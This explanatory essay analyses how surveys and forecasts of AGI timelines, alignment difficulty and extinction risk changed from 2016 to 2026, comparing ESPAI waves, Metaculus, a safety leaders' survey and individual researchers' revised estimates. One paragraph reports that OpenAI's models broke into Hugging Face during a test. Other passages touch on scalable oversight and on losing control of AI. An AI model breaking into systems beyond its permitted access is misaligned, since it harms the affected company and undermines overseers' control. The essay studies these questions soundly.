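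Several people reviewed the argument, and their estimates for all the premises together ranged from far below 1% to more than 75%. Superforecasters later paid by Carlsmith's funders to judge the same premises were generally less worried than he was. These estimates don't measure how hard the reviewers and forecasters think alignment is, because the totals also depend on the other premises. Two people who both give the difficulty premise 40% will differ tenfold in their totals if they disagree only on whether power-seeking would grow until humanity loses control, with one giving that a 50% chance and the other 5%.

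## How expectations changed from 2016 to 2026

Joe Carlsmith raised his estimate of catastrophe from about 5% to more than 10% after publishing his six-premise argument. That change is easy to interpret because one person answered the same question twice. But claims that AI researchers as a group have become more or less worried about alignment nearly always compare answers from different people, and often to different questions.

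### Which comparisons can show a change

The best evidence comes from asking the same question of people chosen in the same way, as AI Impacts does in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). But each wave recruits people who published the year before, so opinion in the field can shift without anyone changing their mind. For example, if half of the 2022 respondents had joined the field since 2016, and were 20 percentage points more likely to call alignment important than the people who had left, the share of respondents calling it important would rise by 10 points.

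In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues found that people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) significantly sooner than people who had studied in North America. If the conferences attract a growing share of authors from Asia, the combined date could plausibly move earlier even if neither group's expectations change.

When different samples answer the same question, differences in their answers mostly reflect differences between the samples. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that adapted ESPAI's question on the chance that AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% in ESPAI's 2023 wave. Respondents had chosen to attend a talk on the subject. The organisers also added a condition about AI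 development being "unimpeded", offered ranges instead of a blank box, and ran the survey more than two years later. The delay probably explains little of the gap, since ESPAI's median had risen only to 10% by December 2024.

Surveys that asked different questions are even weaker evidence of change. In ESPAI's 2024 wave, according to Portfolio, 34% of respondents said that slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, Playtech reports, almost 40% said that development of the most advanced systems should slow down. These figures don't establish that support for a slowdown rose, because ESPAI asked about the speed of all AI projects, Cybernews asked only about the most advanced, and the poll's margin of error of nearly 10 points is larger than the difference. ESPAI asked the same question in 2023 and 2024, and the share who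 preferred slower progress went from 35% to 34%. That share includes respondents who chose "much slower", who rose from 5% to 9% of all respondents.

| Comparison | Same question? | Similar people? |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 and 2022 | Yes | Yes, authors at the same two conferences |
| ESPAI 2022 and 2023 | Yes | Mostly, with six venues instead of two |
| ESPAI 2023 and 2024 | Yes | Yes, but 10% replied instead of 15% |
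| Metaculus dates over the years | Yes | Unknown, since anyone can join or leave |
| ESPAI 2023 and the Harvard audience | Nearly | No |
| ESPAI and the Cybernews poll | No | Partly |
| AE Studio's survey of 2024 and CaML's polls of 2026 | No | Partly |
| ESPAI and the safety leaders' survey of February 2026 | No | No |

### The deadline

In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 18 years closer in two and a half years.

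| Wave | HLMI | Full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 wave, while Grace and colleagues give 2060. The difference may be due to rounding, since 37 years from mid-2022 is mid-2059.

The 13-year drop in the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from 2022 to 2023 is unlikely to be chance. Grace and colleagues tested the drop among respondents who named years for fixed probabilities and got p = 0.0001. Differences in question framing don't account for the drop either. In 2023, respondents who named years for fixed probabilities put HLMI 17 years away, and those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Both forecasts were shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

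Forecasts for individual tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in both 2022 and 2023, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year earlier. Compared with 2016, researchers in 2023 expected HLMI 14 years sooner but 15 of 18 individual tasks later. One possible reason is that short forecasts can be checked sooner. If people in 2016 expected a task by 2021 and nobody had done it by 2022, the forecast had to move later, whereas a forecast for 2061 can't be checked in the same way yet.

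The dates for full automation are much later than those for HLMI, and from 2016 to 2022 they moved in the opposite direction. The two questions differ in their wording and in the questions that come before them. Before dating full automation, respondents estimated when machines could take over four particular jobs, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job first may well lead people to give a later date for all jobs. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

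Grace and colleagues also made a third estimate by asking people how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. Extending each area's progress at a constant rate gave a median of 19 years to reach that level. The same 2023 survey therefore put human-level AI at about 2042, 2047 or 2116, depending on the method.

For this reason, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* advises against quoting a single year. It pools the 2023 answers about tasks and occupations, and suggests saying that full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probably will be (80%) by 2103. That 55-year range is about four times the size of the shift reported in headlines.

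AI Impacts collected its latest ESPAI answers in December 2024, so the survey doesn't cover opinion in 2025 or 2026. Metaculus forecasts do, though the group of forecasters changes over time.

| Date of the forecast | Weak AGI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 2037 | |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The July 2026 figures come from Metaculus's list of questions on AGI. The October 2025 figures come from the page for Anthony's question, where the middle half of forecasts for general AI ran from October 2028 to June 2045.

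Most of the change in the weak-AGI date happened within a few months of 2022. Since October 2025 the date has slipped by about ten months in nine months. That is roughly what would happen if forecasters had learned only that weak AGI had not yet arrived, so the slip need not mean they have become more doubtful. Suppose a forecaster gives weak AGI a constant chance of about 2.9% a month, and so a 50% chance of arriving within two years. If it hasn't arrived after nine months, her median is still two years away, so her forecast date has moved nine months later. Over the same period, the date for general AI moved eight months earlier, and the gap between the two dates shrank from more than five and a half years to about four.

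Other forecasters have also moved, mostly towards earlier dates. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their timelines had become slightly shorter and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Their model predicts when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It used to rely on how long a coding task AI can complete, but nobody knows what length would be enough. Their preferred method now uses uplift, U, the factor by which AI speeds up the engineers at these companies. They estimate how long U − 1 takes to double, d, and extrapolate to the uplift U* that such an AI would provide:

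time remaining = d × log₂[(U* − 1) / (U − 1)].

For example, if AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast (U = 1.5), the threshold U* is 5, and U − 1 doubles every six months, then reaching the threshold takes three doublings, or 18 months. The result still depends on guessing the threshold, but raising U* from 5 to 9 adds only six months.

AI has recently progressed faster than most forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have forecast well. Todd's own forecasts for the end of 2026, which critics had called hype, were too slow.

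This is a reason to suspect that ESPAI's 2042 is too late, though not a strong one. The forecasts Todd scored were mostly short-range and came from a period of fast progress, and in the tally of older Metaculus questions, forecasters had expected too much to happen. Superforecasters may also have corrected themselves since. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a spring 2026 survey, they expected AI to succeed on 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2028. The median expert expected this by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037.

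### Less time for the same problem

As with the Metaculus question on the control problem, a forecaster's chance of a solution in time can fall even if she learns nothing about alignment. Suppose she has always expected a solution around 2045, give or take ten years, and takes her AGI date from ESPAI with the same uncertainty. If the two dates are independent, the two-date formula gives her an 86% chance that the solution comes first when HLMI is expected in 2060, 56% when it is expected in 2047, and 42% when it is expected in 2042. If she used the question about full automation instead, she would be almost certain of success in every case, since even 2098 is about 50 years after she expects a solution. Her choice of question affects her estimate more than the change in forecasts between 2016 and 2024 does.

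An earlier deadline removes the later years, when most of the research would happen if the field keeps growing. Moving the deadline from 2060 to 2042 halves the time left after 2024, from 36 years to 18. If the amount of alignment research grows by 10% a year, the same change removes about 85% of the research that would have been done by 2060.

This assumes that whatever brings AGI closer does not also speed up alignment research. If AI helps with that research, the solution should come sooner too. If the expected solution date moved nine years closer while HLMI moved 18, her chance of alignment being solved first would fall from 86% to 66% instead of 42%. It would stay at 86% only if the solution date also moved 18 years closer.

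The surveyed researchers do not seem to have concluded that a shorter timeline makes a bad outcome more likely. Between 2022 and 2023, their forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but the share who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome of HLMI fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean probability fell from 14% to 9%. Perhaps respondents did not connect how soon HLMI would arrive with how well it would turn out, or perhaps the chatbots that shortened their timelines also seemed easier to steer than they had expected. ESPAI can't distinguish between these explanations, because it has no question about whether alignment will be solved in time.

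### From too early to no longer necessary

Researchers became more concerned about safety before their timelines shortened. In 2016, about two thirds of respondents thought working on Russell's problem was less valuable than working on other problems in AI. According to Portfolio, the share who wanted safety research to have more priority rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022, while the expected date of HLMI did not change, and by another four points, to 72%, by 2024.

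Hopes for HLMI also fell, with the median chance of an extremely good outcome dropping from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022. A 2019 survey by other researchers, which Grace and colleagues cite, covered authors at the same two conferences and also found 20%, so the drop probably came after that. The 2019 survey put the median chance of an extremely bad outcome at 2%, compared with 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. This is weak evidence that fear dipped and recovered, because people answer in round numbers and a few of them can move a median that small.

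The most noticeable recent change among specialists has been towards optimism. According to Transformer, many people working with AI in the 2010s thought alignment might have to succeed on the first attempt. They must have been a minority of the field, since few researchers in 2016 thought the problem was worth working on yet. As late as 2019, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun were debating whether AI could ever learn human values. The most impressive systems of the time learned by trial and error in simulations. AlphaGo Zero, for example, mastered Go by playing millions of games against itself, and it was not clear how such a system would learn anything about what people care about.

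Language models changed expectations because they first learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Adrià Garriga-Alonso says that the result "understands human values fairly innately now". Dario Amodei similarly says that models pick up humanlike motivations from this text. Anthropic's written principles for its model Claude depend on this understanding of values, since a model has to know what "harmless" means before it can follow an instruction to be harmless.

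However, a system can understand people's values without acting on them, just as a con artist can understand what his victims want and still cheat them. A language model in place of the earlier hospital scheduler would probably know that cleaning matters. That removes some of the difficulty in Russell's passage but helps much less with inner alignment.

The optimists' other argument is that developers can learn from mistakes. Jan Leike told Transformer that Anthropic can develop its safeguards step by step along with its models. Researchers also deliberately create misaligned models to test methods on, calling them model organisms after the animals biologists study. Garriga-Alonso, who points to smooth progress, also thinks that the cost of each new model and its slow improvement during training will prevent any one model from gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else.

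Leike and Evan Hubinger share some of this optimism, but both say that the hardest part has not started. Leike says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, expects "lots of stuff" to break once models are far more capable than people. Even if progress is smooth, methods that depend on people checking a model's work can stop working when people can't check it.

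Most researchers surveyed in 2016 put a low value on alignment work, but their forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2061. That result doesn't show that alignment will be ready in time, and neither does Garriga-Alonso's loss of interest in alignment work, which is one researcher's view.

### Researchers who revised their estimates

The largest published revision is by David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even with no further progress on alignment. Transformer reports that he finds current models more aligned than he had anticipated. He is also hopeful about scalable oversight, in which people use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones.

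A change this large needs strong evidence. Using the middle of each range, Dalrymple's estimate of the chance of extinction fell from 45% to 6.5%, which cuts the odds about twelvefold, from 0.82 to 0.07. By Bayes' rule, whatever he learned should be about twelve times as likely if AI will not cause extinction as if it will. But if alignment becomes difficult only above human level, well-behaved models are unsurprising in either case. Suppose the chance of seeing models as well behaved as today's is 95% if AI will not cause extinction and 60% if it will. Seeing them is then 1.6 times as likely in the first case, and should lower an estimate of 45% only to 34%. For people who accept Leike's remark about easy mode, the good behavior of current models therefore does not justify a drop as large as Dalrymple's, though he may have other reasons.

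Greenblatt has also been pleasantly surprised by how well basic methods of scalable oversight have worked, although people have put less effort into them than he had hoped. He has written that existential risk from misalignment could come down to 7%, which is within Dalrymple's range of 5–8%, but their assumptions are nearly opposite. Dalrymple assumes no further progress on alignment, while Greenblatt's figure requires political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety. Greenblatt thinks the risk depends a great deal on how hard people try.

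Russell similarly thinks aligned AI is possible but doesn't expect it without regulation. A researcher can therefore become much more optimistic that alignment is solvable while hardly changing her forecast of whether companies will solve it.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has moved the other way. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he warned there is now a "meaningful risk" that people will very soon lose control of AI, with disastrous, irreversible results. His view seems to have changed mainly on timing. "Meaningful" could mean 3% or 30%, so the size of his shift can't be compared with Dalrymple's.

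Many of the other alarming figures from that month are standalone estimates rather than revisions. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech press report, covers video interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research conducted with current and former employees of leading AI companies. In them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the risk of extinction at 10% or more, which he calls absurdly high. Neither his figure nor Geoffrey Irving's 50%, from the same interviews, is accompanied by an earlier estimate from the same person. Palisade acknowledges that its sample is not representative, because it approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. It had released 12 of its 22 interviews.

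The public debate changed. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article says the pessimists had been losing the argument for most of the previous two years. It credits their return to that summer's incidents, starting with OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test. More people may now be listening to worried researchers even if the number of worried researchers hasn't grown. In a Cybernews poll taken after the incidents, 30.4% of respondents found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. But Cybernews had not asked the question before the summer, so the poll can't show whether the incidents changed anyone's mind.

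### The safety leaders' survey of February 2026

In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security answered a survey before the event. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs this small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk. Fifty-nine attendees agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and 73% gave a date of 2035 or earlier.

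Set beside ESPAI, these results could easily pass for a sharp rise in alarm.

| | ESPAI, December 2024 | Safety leaders, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 1,580 authors at AI venues | 59 invited attendees |
| Event | Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at any time | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, no cause named |
| Median | 10% | 25% |
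| Mean | 18.3% | 34.1% |
| AI milestone | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | AI can fully automate more than 90% of the jobs of 2025 |
| Date for a 50% chance | 2042 | 2033 |

The most important difference is who was surveyed. People who think the danger is remote are unlikely to build a career around it or be invited, and people who expect AGI in 2080 have less reason to make a career of AI safety. A gap between the two groups would probably have appeared in any year.

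The questions differ too. The leaders' question doesn't mention AI, so it covers disasters from any cause, and one respondent was thinking largely of nuclear war following a collapse of civilisation. It also omits the word "severe", and respondents disagreed about what disempowerment means. One would not count a future in which AI had replaced humans if human preferences still had a major influence on it. The leaders gave dates for AGI that can leave up to a tenth of jobs to people, while HLMI must be able to do every task. Several respondents said they would have given an earlier date for jobs done on a computer.

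Earlier estimates from existential-risk specialists don't provide a baseline either. In 2022, 15 such experts gave a median 4.75% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, according to Grace and colleagues. The question did not cover disempowerment, which some of the leaders in 2026 considered much more likely than extinction.

The survey had no question on whether alignment will be solved. The closest question was whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The average was −0.14, and people who expected AGI after 2032 accounted for most of the lean towards "less". For takeovers by humans using AI, the average was +0.78. Respondents could also pick up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, and 15% picked technical AI safety research, which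 came tenth out of 14.

These answers could mean that the leaders think alignment is going well, that alignment already gets a large share of the effort, or that the leaders don't expect more research to help. Some people may also have treated the total as fixed, so they had to mark one thing down to favour another. In essays shared for the meeting, some attendees argued that alignment could be solvable and that developers had largely dealt with the worrying signs in recent models, while others thought current models were meaningfully misaligned. Attendees also disagreed on whether using AI to do alignment research amounts to a strategy.

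Among these 59 leaders, those who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25. Differences in AGI dates therefore account for roughly 6% of the variation in their risk estimates (the square of the correlation). A nearer deadline should make a forecaster more pessimistic if nothing else changes, but other disagreements mattered far more in this group.
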